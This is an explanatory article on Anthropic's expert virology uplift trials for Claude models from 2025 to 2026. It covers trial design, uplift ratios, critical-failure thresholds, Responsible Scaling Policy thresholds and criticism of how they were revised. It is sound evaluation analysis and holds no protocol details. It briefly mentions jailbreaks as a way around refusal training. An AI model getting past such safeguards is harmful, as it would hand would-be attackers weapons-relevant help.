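# The Claude Opus 4.5 expert virology uplift trial

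## What an expert uplift trial measures, and the tests before November 2025

The AI company Anthropic reported the Claude Opus 4.5 expert virology uplift trial in November 2025, when it released the language model. PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group had the model, and a control group had only the internet. The model's *System Card* (2025) reports that the experts with the model scored 1.97 times as high on average as the control group, but that their protocols still contained an average of 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. A single critical failure would probably be enough to make a protocol fail.

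"Uplift" is how much better people with an AI model perform a task than people without one. Developers measure it in biology because a model might help someone who could not otherwise make a biological weapon to make one, or help a capable team make a more harmful one. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) gives two reasons for the company's particular concern with biology. A virus used in an attack can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper materials and equipment have weakened barriers that used to hold people back. Anthropic considers the risk low-probability but high-impact, and says its own staff debate how large it is.

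### From quiz scores to trials

The easiest way to test a model is to ask it questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* shows that on published multiple-choice question sets in biology, models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and have since passed them on most sets. On a virology troubleshooting set from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, experts averaged 22.1% even on questions in their own specialities, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%.

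Such a score is weak evidence of what a person could do with the model. Someone in the middle of a real project has to work out what to ask, without the complete questions and answer key that come with a question set. Anthropic reported an example of this problem in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models it released in May 2025. On a set of unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45. Taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised the score to 0.81. Anthropic considered the lower figure more faithful because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right.

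Quiz scores and trials with people can even move in opposite directions. In the same round of tests, Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor Claude Sonnet 3.7, while people working with Opus 4 gained far more than people working with Sonnet 3.7 had. (Anthropic put little trust in the question scores, since human grading made them noisy.)

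A controlled uplift trial brings people into the measurement. The organisers form two groups and set both the same task with the same time limit. One group may use the model. The control group gets only the internet, which is what an attacker would fall back on without the model. Graders then mark everyone's work against a rubric, a scoring guide that fixes in advance what earns marks and what counts as a serious error, and the organisers divide one mean by the other:

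uplift ratio = mean score of the model-assisted group ÷ mean score of the control group

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Ratios above 1 are easy to misread because they depend on the control group as much as on the model. If full marks are 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 4 when the control group averages 25%, or 2 when it averages 50%. An easier task or a longer deadline can therefore lower the ratio even if the model stays the same. Work that would fail in practice can also produce a high ratio, so graders count critical failures separately.

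A written trial does not measure access to materials, an attacker's persistence, or tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Anthropic says it is not sure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model.

### The policy behind the trial

Anthropic runs these tests because it has made its releases depend on the results. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy pairs capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. In November 2025, two of the thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

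The lower threshold, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic considers what attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start, could achieve with the model compared with the online resources of 2023. It acknowledges in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. A model at this threshold needs the ASL-3 Standard, which Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes as protection against sophisticated non-state attackers. The standard includes classifiers, which are separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. It also includes more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model without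 safeguards.

CBRN-4, which Anthropic added in March 2025, concerns state weapons programmes of moderate means that already employ experts. Under the working definition, a model reaches this threshold if a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" could use it to approximate a world-class state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected the threshold to require an ASL-4 Standard, whose contents it had not yet published. It recruited experts for the virology trial because it needed to know whether people with doctoral training do better with the model. Improvement among novices is relevant to CBRN-3.

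Under the policy, Anthropic must show that a model is far enough below a threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. Most of its tests are therefore *rule-out* tests, in which a result below a set line is grounds for concluding that the model lacks the capability. *Rule-in* tests are meant to establish that the model has the capability. They set a higher bar, take more effort and typically involve trials with people. By November 2025 Anthropic had added that crossing a rule-out line means only that the test can no longer rule out the capability, and that a rule-in result is not decisive either, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judge the evidence as a whole.

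For two long virology tasks that models carried out on their own, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 concerns and a score above 80% as a rule-in result. Scores in between called for more testing. In May 2025, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Anthropic said that its concern had increased but did not declare that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks a capability if the model could have answered but refused. Anthropic trains its released models to decline dangerous requests, but an attacker might get around that training with a jailbreak (a prompting technique that defeats the safeguards) or might steal the weights. The RSP therefore calls for tests on *helpful-only* models, Anthropic's term for models without the safety training that could hide a capability. These are usually a better guide to the upper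 limit of what a model can do, but on one of the long virology tasks in May, the finished models outscored their helpful-only variants.

Trials with people take longer than automated tests, so they tend to use an earlier snapshot than the released model. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared automated scores and concluded that the earlier helpful-only snapshot performed as well as the released model. For Claude Sonnet 4, it thought the trial snapshot was probably weaker than the released model, in which case the trial would have understated the uplift.

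### Early results: no measurable benefit

The first experiments showed little sign of uplift. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment, similar in design to its own later trials, that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and those written with only the internet.

In 2024 Anthropic tested for uplift in a laboratory. Eight participants worked through basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The null result is hard to interpret because a model can add little when the control group already succeeds, and a trial with eight people could reveal only a very large difference.

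Anthropic drew a different lesson from the pilot, which was that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many specialists suppose if people could manage the work with a web search. This inference is weak because the protocols were simple and a dangerous virus may require much more difficult skills. Anthropic itself called the pilot very small and later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study.

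### The acquisition-plan trial of May 2025

The written trial Anthropic reported with Opus 4 gave a much stronger signal. Groups of 8 to 10 participants, whom Anthropic recruited through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with extended thinking, research tools, and no safeguards. Participants could use any software and got no hints on how to use it. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

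The control group averaged 25% (± 13 points), participants with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (± 11), and participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% (± 13). Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested in the previous round, had a ratio of 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, but participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer than the control group.

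Anthropic had set two thresholds for the uplift ratio. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It also gave a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as an alternative to the upper threshold. Anthropic derived these thresholds from an analysis of real-world threats and applied similar ones to a written exercise. It considered this cautious because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

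With the control group at 25%, a ratio of 5 would have required a score of 125%. The alternative was also out of reach if "raw uplift" means the gap between the two averages. The trial could therefore reassure Anthropic or fail to reassure it, but could hardly have done more. The lower mark was close. Opus 4 users would have reached it with an average of 70%, or if the control group had averaged 22.5%. In groups of 8 to 10 people whose scores vary this much, chance could easily produce a shift of that size.

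Although 2.53 was within the acceptable range, Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out CBRN-3. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4, which scored 1.70, under the older ASL-2 Standard.

The trial was one part of the case for putting Opus 4 under ASL-3. Deloitte specialists who questioned the models over three days noted that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before. It also states that Anthropic had decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7, before these results came in, to give its next most advanced model the stronger safeguards whether or not it needed them. The uplift result therefore supported a step that Anthropic was already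 preparing. The company described this step as provisional. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and said it might withdraw the protections if further tests showed that the model had not.

Trials of this kind were rare at the time. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

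This trial differs from the November virology trial in nearly everything that determines what the reported ratio means. The two are easy to confuse because the same company reported both results as a ratio and Deloitte was involved in both.

| | Acquisition-plan trial (May 2025) | Virology protocol trial (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices | PhD-level experts |
| Task | A plan for acquiring a biological weapon | A step-by-step protocol for reconstructing one virus |
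| Time | Up to two days | Four days |
| RSP threshold at issue | CBRN-3 | CBRN-4 |
| Ratio that would raise concern | Above 2.8 | Above 2 |

The 2.53 for Opus 4 and the 1.97 for Opus 4.5 come from different people doing different work, so comparing them doesn't show that the newer model was less helpful.

In May 2025 Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 fell short of CBRN-4, and it relied on the creative biology questions, a set of computational tasks and one specialist's conversations with the model over two days. Its next major release, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model lists only automated tests, because the company judged that the model had not improved enough to require a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them. The published evidence on CBRN-4 for both models included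 no trial of what experts could produce with the model's help.

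## The November 2025 trial: design, scores and the decision it informed

Anthropic filled that gap with the virology trial of Opus 4.5. Anthropic considered reconstructing a difficult virus to be representative of the specialised knowledge needed to work with catastrophic agents. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric. Both groups had four days, and the model-assisted group used the earlier helpful-only snapshot.

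The trial's task, reconstructing a virus, covers only part of CBRN-4. A model could reach that threshold by helping a state programme design novel weapons, by greatly speeding up its existing work, or by making the work technically much easier. The task mostly tests the last of these. Participants did not have to design a new agent, and because they all had the same deadline, the trial did not measure how much time the model could save.

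### The two warning signals

Before the trial, Anthropic chose two results that would each count as "an important signal of increasing model capabilities". One was an uplift ratio above 2, and the other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 (25%) in the model-assisted group. Only the ratio depends on how well the control group does. Anthropic describes these signals as pre-registered, though it cites no public record of the plan.

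Anthropic also called both thresholds highly conservative, mainly because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol non-viable. A group averaging 4.4 critical failures would trigger the warning even though most of its protocols would presumably still fail. This is a good argument about the failure count, but it applies less well to the ratio, which can be high even if no protocol would work.

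Anthropic added that writing a protocol may correlate poorly with carrying one out. That makes the trial less informative, but it doesn't make the thresholds cautious, because the error could go either way. Someone without the necessary tacit knowledge can fail with a sound protocol, and an experienced team might notice and fix a mistake that graders had counted as fatal.

### The scores

Anthropic published results for two older models alongside those for Opus 4.5. The control means and gains below are calculations from its figures.

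| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score with the model | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668 |
| Uplift ratio | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.97 |
| Mean score of the control group (calculated) | 0.305 | 0.274 | 0.339 |
| Gain over the control group (calculated) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Mean critical failures with the model, out of 18 | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 |

Dividing a model-assisted group's mean score by its uplift ratio gives the mean score of its control group:

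control mean for Opus 4.5 = 0.668 ÷ 1.97 ≈ 0.339

Experts with only the internet earned about a third of the available marks, and experts with Opus 4.5 earned about two thirds. The ratio of the two mean scores would have reached 2 if the Opus 4.5 group had averaged about 0.678, only 0.01 higher than its actual result, or if the control group had averaged 0.334 instead of 0.339.

Participants in the Opus 4 trial had two days instead of four, which complicates comparisons between the trials. Anthropic attributes the higher control score in the Opus 4.5 trial to the longer deadline. Experts with twice as long to search, read and revise can write a better protocol without any model. Anthropic therefore compared each model-assisted group with the control group from its own trial. Dividing the four-day Opus 4.5 score by the two-day control score would have given a ratio of 2.44, which would have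 included the effect of the extra time.

Using the matching control group removes this advantage only if extra time helps both groups equally. Between the two trials, the mean score rose by 0.170 with a model and by about 0.065 in the control group. If extra time did help both groups equally, the better model accounts for the remaining 0.105. But experts with a model might gain more from extra days, for instance by having it check several drafts, or less, if most of the model's help comes on the first day. The published results are not enough to separate these effects.

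The longer deadline also made it harder to reach a ratio of 2. Doubling the control score required a mean of 0.678 in the four-day trial, but would have required only 0.547 with the two-day control score. Because the maximum score is 1, the four-day control mean of 0.339 limits the ratio to 2.95, whereas the two-day mean of 0.274 would allow a ratio of up to 3.65.

For the same reason, the ratios make the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 look small. The ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, but the gain over the control group grew by almost half, from 0.22 to 0.33. With Sonnet 3.7, the model-assisted group closed about 14% of the gap between the control score and a perfect score, compared with about 31% for Opus 4 and about 50% for Opus 4.5.

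### What "non-viable" means

Marks are awarded across many steps, but one serious error can ruin the procedure, so a protocol can earn two thirds of the marks and still be useless. Experts with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures, and the average would have had to be 1.3 lower to trigger the warning. It had fallen by 2.56 since the Opus 4 trial, about twice that remaining difference.

Part of that fall may also have come from the two extra days. Anthropic could correct the scores for the extra time by using each trial's control group. Readers cannot do the same for critical failures, because the text of the system card doesn't give the control groups' counts.

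In explaining its release decision, Anthropic wrote that the model "still produced critical errors that yielded non-viable protocols". It based this judgment on the written protocols and reported no laboratory test of any of them. The rubric's premise is only that a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol.

An average of 5.8 critical failures also does not show that every protocol contained one. If ten people had used the model, the average would still be 5.8 if nine of them averaged 6.4 critical failures and the tenth made none. One good protocol could matter more than the average, since a weapons programme needs only one that works, provided its staff can tell which one it is. After the May acquisition-plan trial, Anthropic stated that every participant's work contained critical failures, but it did not state this about the virology trial. There is no evidence that any of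 the virology protocols was free of critical failures, but the published averages cannot rule it out.

### The missing statistical details

The text of the system card does not give the number of participants or any measure of uncertainty around the averages. It also does not explain how Anthropic or Deloitte assigned experts to the groups. Random assignment would make it unlikely that most of the stronger virologists were in one group. The text also does not state whether the graders knew which protocols came from people with the model. Knowing this could have influenced their marks.

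The accompanying chart shows a range around the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.5*, his review of the system card, that 1.97 is not much less than 2 and that the range had started to include the red threshold line.

If, for example, each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, the 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 1.97 would run from roughly 1.45 to 2.5. With 40 people in each group, it would still run from about 1.7 to 2.2. With the same standard deviation, Anthropic would have needed around 3,000 experts in each group to distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from a ratio of 2.

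The trial is much better evidence that Opus 4.5 helped. If scores varied about as much as in the example, chance would be an unlikely explanation for a gain of 0.33, even in fairly small groups. But Anthropic used the trial to rule out a capability, which depends on whether the true ratio could be above 2. A stricter test would rule out the capability only if the whole confidence interval lay below the threshold. If the range in the chart is a confidence interval, Opus 4.5 would not have passed that test.

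### The CBRN-4 decision

Anthropic determined that Opus 4.5 did not cross the CBRN-4 threshold and released it under the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, wrote a report on the evidence. A separate internal team reviewed and criticised the report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

Anthropic relied heavily on the virology trial because the other CBRN-4 tests offered less reassurance. It reported that Opus 4.5 scored 0.732 on a set of bioinformatics questions, compared with 0.623 for people with relevant PhDs, so this test could no longer rule anything out. The model passed the rule-out threshold on three of six computational biology tasks, the same three that earlier models had passed. On the creative biology questions it scored 0.524, slightly above the 0.488 that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus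 4.1 each scored. Anthropic does not treat that test as a strong rule-out because it doesn't know what score would be worrying.

Anthropic also ran an expert red-teaming exercise, in which a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model over two days about devising and designing biological weapons. The exercise covered the novel threats that the protocol trial left out. The specialist found that Opus 4.5, unlike previous models, could generate some creative and credible ideas for enhanced biological threats. It also made fewer critical errors under expert questioning. Anthropic called the findings a preliminary early warning sign and planned further tests. The findings rest on one person's judgment, with no control group or fixed threshold, but they are consistent with the trial's results.

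The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the model, red-teaming it for at least two to three days during a one-week window. CAISI examined whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and propose novel ideas for biological threats. Anthropic described these tests but published no findings.

The system card gives two rather different accounts of how close the model was to the CBRN-4 threshold. Anthropic wrote in the section on the release decision that the rule-out was "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like" and that a clear rule-out might soon be difficult or impossible. It judged in the section on its biological tests that current models were "significantly far away" from CBRN-4.

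The more confident sentence may have been carried over from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published two months earlier, which contains an almost identical one. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it could confidently rule out the capabilities requiring ASL-4 safeguards, based on automated tests alone. In the later card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described current models only as "short of" the threshold. The passage about the release decision is probably the better guide to Anthropic's view of Opus 4.5, since it discusses that model's results specifically.

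Anthropic also acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the state weapons programmes that CBRN-4 concerns, partly because it lacked access to restricted information, and that it did not know how to translate particular capabilities into real-world risk. Even a very precise uplift ratio would therefore have left Anthropic unsure how close the model was to CBRN-4. The company said it would prioritise work on threat models, tests and safeguards that could support a more precise judgment.

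### Criticism of the decision

Mowshowitz accepted that Opus 4.5 did not need ASL-4 safeguards, but he objected to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. He wanted a far more specific definition of ASL-4, since the public cannot check whether a model has crossed a vague threshold. He also criticised the absence of any CAISI results and said the evidence as a whole was not especially reassuring.

Mowshowitz also objected to how much discretion Anthropic's leaders have. He thought that a positive rule-in result should by itself trigger the stronger safeguards except in extraordinary circumstances. He argued that if a rule-out test stops working, Anthropic should replace it with another test, not with its leaders' general impression of the model. He quoted Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who considered the model safe enough but called the change "a concerning shift from benchmarks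 to vibes".

Anthropic can reply that no single test should have that much authority. In the uplift trial, a result of 2.01 would have meant almost the same as 1.97, and protocols with several critical failures would probably not have worked in either case. A rule that automatically required ASL-4 safeguards above 2 would have given too much weight to a difference of a few hundredths. But the same reasoning weakens the reassurance Anthropic can take from having stayed below 2, because a result so close to the threshold does little to show that the model was safe.

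The stronger grounds for the decision are the critical failures and the model's modest improvement over its predecessors on most automated tests. These make a sudden jump to CBRN-4 unlikely, but the argument weakens if small improvements continue from one model to the next. Anthropic acknowledges this problem when discussing the creative biology questions, warning that gradual changes can hide the crossing of an important threshold.

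Outside review would help more than more precise scores. Deloitte designed the trial, but it did so for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot examine the protocols or the rubric. Publishing them could spread dangerous knowledge. Anthropic could still have reported the group sizes, the assignment method, the control groups' critical failures and the number of protocols without any critical failure, none of which would help someone build a weapon.

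Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with publishing far more than Google had for Gemini 3 Pro, and he saw improvised judgments of this kind at every developer. He argued that by the time of Opus 5, Anthropic should have full ASL-4 safeguards in practice and should have defined ASL-5. Anthropic asked more virology experts for feedback on the trial and said it might update the thresholds as it learned more. It updated them for Claude Opus 4.6, when it also restated the Opus 4.5 results.

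## How the trial and its threshold changed in 2026

Anthropic repeated the virology trial with Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. For the first time in the published series, people with a newer model did worse than people with an older one. Experts with Opus 4.6 averaged a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures. Anthropic listed 0.61 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, and 0.50 and 8.4 for Opus 4.

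### Two sets of scores for Opus 4.5

These figures differ from the 0.668 and 5.8 that Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 in November. Anthropic did not explain the difference. Neither the account of the trial nor the changelog of the revised Opus 4.6 card mentions it, though the changelog lists corrections to other tests as small as a tenth of a percentage point.

Rounding can't explain the change in the Opus 4.5 figures. A new rubric or new graders for the whole series is also unlikely, because either would probably have changed both models' scores, and the Opus 4 results still match the November ones once rounded. The restated Opus 4.5 score is worse, but the restated number of critical failures is slightly better.

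Removing one participant cannot explain the new average either. Anthropic later gave the size of the Opus 4.5 group as ten. If the group originally had eleven people, the removed person would have needed a score of about 1.2, and the maximum was 1. Anthropic may have had the Opus 4.5 protocols marked again or averaged a different set of protocols, but these are guesses.

The change matters because the original uplift ratio, 1.97, was close to the warning threshold of 2. With the control mean implied by the November results (about 0.339), a score of 0.61 gives a ratio of 1.80. But the control scores may have changed too, and Anthropic did not restate them in the text. The November ratio may have been close to the threshold partly because of how the trial was scored.

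### Why a newer model might score lower

Opus 4.6 was probably not worse at biology than Opus 4.5. It scored 0.603 on the creative biology questions, compared with 0.524 for Opus 4.5, and was the first Claude model to pass the rule-out threshold on all six computational biology tasks. It did slightly worse on one of the long virology tasks, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.845 for Opus 4.5.

Anthropic suggested that the deadlines might explain some of the difference between the two trials, since the Opus 4.6 groups had three days and the Opus 4.5 groups had four. In April, Anthropic added that participants in both trials had 16 hours to do the task. This weakened the explanation, because the extra day gave the Opus 4.5 groups more time to rest and reconsider but no more working time.

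The participants were also different people, with only ten using each model, so a few stronger virologists in one group could have the same effect as a better model. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, as in the earlier example, the averages of two groups of ten would differ by 0.09 or more about one time in eight, even if both models helped equally.

So the result is poor evidence that Opus 4.6 was less helpful. If chance and small changes in the conditions can make a stronger model score below a weaker one, the trial could also miss a real increase in danger of the same size. This was awkward for Anthropic, which wrote that it had relied mainly on uplift trials and expert red-teaming, and that its automated tests for CBRN-4 were largely saturated, meaning that models now scored too high for the tests to rule anything out.

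### From 4.5 critical failures to 1.8

In February, Anthropic also lowered the threshold for a warning from an average of 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, a tenth of the possible 18. The new threshold is much harder for a model to reach.

Anthropic said it made the change after further analysis and consultation with experts. It believed the new threshold better represented the bottlenecks people face when trying to turn a complex protocol into physical work. It did not publish the analysis. It also did not mention the other warning signal, an uplift ratio above 2, in its account of the February trial.

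A simplified calculation shows how far apart the two lines are. Suppose, as an illustration only, that the 18 failures are independent and equally likely. If the average protocol contains *m* of them, then:

chance of an error-free protocol = (1 − *m*/18)^18

| Mean critical failures | Chance that one protocol is error-free | Chance of at least one error-free protocol among ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 (Opus 4.5, as first published) | 0.09% | 0.9% |
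| 4.5 (old line) | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 1.8 (new line) | 15% | 80% |

Real errors are correlated, and some are more likely than others. Some experts are much better than others, and one early misunderstanding can cause several later failures, so errors tend to pile up in the weaker protocols. For a given average, this makes error-free protocols more common than the formula predicts. Differences in difficulty between steps have the opposite effect. If everyone gets the same single step wrong and the other 17 right, the average is only one error per protocol, but no protocol works.

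Even so, the illustration supports part of Anthropic's case, because a group just below the old threshold would still produce very few usable protocols. Anthropic had also warned in November that it might update its thresholds. The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose 6.6 critical failures were above both the old and new thresholds.

The objection is that Anthropic changed the threshold after seeing how its models performed, which setting a threshold in advance is meant to prevent. Opus 4.5 had just narrowly missed triggering one warning signal and moved closer to triggering the other. Anthropic then made the critical-failure signal harder to trigger and stopped mentioning the ratio.

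Calling the old line too cautious doesn't fully answer this, because Anthropic had described it as a signal of increasing capability, and such a signal is most useful early. On the illustrative figures, a group of ten that reached the new line would probably already have written a protocol with no critical failures. The new line may be a better estimate of when protocols start to become usable, but a warning at that point is late. Anthropic could have kept the old line of 4.5 as an early signal and added the new line of 1.8 as a more serious one.

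### The creative biology trial

In February Anthropic also reported a second trial, which tested whether a model could help people invent something new, something the virology trial had not tested.

Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology took part. Some used the model with web search and extended thinking, while the control group had only the internet. Both groups had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Several expert graders, including former government staff, marked the reports independently.

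Anthropic had decided in advance that a result would be worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded at the task. The model-assisted group scored about twice as high as the control group and produced more high-scoring reports. But the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

This rule is more sensible than a ratio alone. It also means that Anthropic treated a result of about 2 differently in the two trials, because a ratio above 2 had been a warning by itself in the virology trial.

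Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which is a reason to doubt the apparent decline in the virology trial. But there were too few participants to show that the models were equally helpful.

Anthropic also expanded its expert red-teaming from one specialist to more than a dozen. The experts found Opus 4.6 useful for summarising research and producing ideas quickly, but they also found that it was overconfident, invented citations and struggled to tell valuable ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold and released it under the ASL-3 Standard, but again said that the rule-out was less clear than it would like. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

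### Mythos Preview passes the old line

The revised threshold made a practical difference two months later, in April 2026, when Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview. People using this considerably more capable model, which Anthropic did not release to the general public, averaged 4.3 critical failures.

| Group | Size | Days | Mean critical failures | Below 4.5? | Below 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
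| People with Opus 4.5 (restated) | 10 | 4 | 5.6 | No | No |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 | No | No |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | n/a | 4.0 | Yes | No |

Under the November rule, this would have been an important warning signal. Anthropic compared the result only with the new line and did not mention that it had passed the old one. With twelve people, an average of 4.3 is too close to 4.5 to tell which side of the old line the model was on. But the 1.97 for Opus 4.5 was just as uncertain, and Anthropic had treated it as below the threshold.

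Anthropic gave more detail about the trial than before. The participants were PhD-level biologists without expertise in bioweapons or defence. The rubric had 96 points, and any one of the 18 critical failures would guarantee that the whole procedure failed, whereas in November Anthropic had said only that one would probably be enough. The control group had eleven people in the Opus 4.5 trial and six in the later round, which is very few given that any measure of uplift depends on this group.

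Mythos Preview, the newer model, reduced the average number of critical failures per protocol by 2.3 compared with Opus 4.6, but the best protocol in each group had two. Nobody in either group wrote a complete protocol.

At least ten of the twelve Mythos Preview users made four or more critical failures, so most must have been close to the average. If failures were independent and equally likely, about four of the twelve users should have made fewer than four failures. This weakly suggests that nearly everyone failed some of the same steps. If so, progress could stall at those steps for a while, or a model that helped users past them could make many protocols viable at once. Anthropic did not publish how often participants failed each step, so outsiders can't check this.

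Anthropic gave Mythos Preview extra tools and had it write five protocols without human help. These scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the protocols that people had written with the model, and contained three to five critical failures each. Judged by the written protocols alone, the biologists added little or nothing to what the model could do by itself. Someone with much less training might therefore be able to obtain a similar document, although an expert would be better placed to find its mistakes and carry it out. Anthropic stressed that there would be a large gap between even a perfect protocol and its execution.

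### Known weapons and novel weapons

The trial had also moved to a different part of Anthropic's risk assessment by the time of the Mythos Preview results. The company had introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy later in February, and CB-1 and CB-2 had replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 for chemical and biological weapons.

CB-1, which is close to the old CBRN-3, concerns known weapons. A model reaches this threshold if the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Under Anthropic's April definition, a model reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, produce and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

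In November, Anthropic used the virology trial to argue that Opus 4.5 fell short of CBRN-4, the higher threshold. In April, it classified the same trial as evidence about known weapons, because the participants were working towards a known and published protocol. That description of the task is reasonable, but it weakens the earlier argument about CBRN-4.

The trial does not match CB-1 exactly either, because its participants had doctorates and CB-1 is about people with basic technical training. Anthropic reasoned that a model can have CB-1 capabilities only if it can bring together published knowledge and give the sort of guidance a typical expert could. The trial can test for those abilities, but it does not show what a novice could do with the guidance.

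The new classification also made the virology trial's result less important. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, so it applied the CB-1 safeguards. A better or worse result would probably not have changed them. Anthropic based its decision about CB-2 on other evidence, mainly expert red-teaming and a trial in which ten biologists tried to devise catastrophic scenarios. The graders judged that none of the ten plans was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

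Anthropic acknowledged that the wording of CB-2 was too broad. Read literally, "significant help" would include making a weapons team generally more productive, which Mythos Preview and many other models could already do. The company said it meant a much larger change, like giving attackers continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the policy to match.

Anthropic had done so by June, when it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also thought the model could probably help well-resourced expert teams develop novel weapons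 faster and materially improve their chances of success.

Such a model would probably have crossed CB-2 as Anthropic had worded it in April. The revision made the threshold more specific, which critics of the Opus 4.5 decision had asked for, but it also removed a plausible reason to say that Mythos 5 had crossed it. Anthropic still added classifiers to Fable 5, the generally available version, to restrict advanced biological research, and planned to give vetted users access to those capabilities through Mythos 5.

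### Other tests take its place

The virology protocol trial is absent from Anthropic's published lists of biological tests for Mythos 5 in June and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic says it may omit demanding work such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, but this can't explain the omission for Mythos 5, which it called its most capable model yet. A likelier reason is that Anthropic already treated these models as having CB-1 capabilities, so another test on a known virus would have done little to change its assessment.

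Anthropic put more weight on whether a model could replace rare expertise. In one exercise with Mythos 5, six biologists worked on protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease, each paired with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic called this the strongest CB-2 signal from any single test of the model.

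Six teams are too few to establish that the model removed the advantage of specialist knowledge, and no group worked without the model. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The exercise was also defensive, so participants did not face all the problems of making and using a weapon.

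For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. The public evidence supports this. Experts found that the model rarely produced novel ideas, presented guesses as figures and made mistakes that only knowledgeable users tended to catch. But the conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of a few people. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it 0 out of 4.

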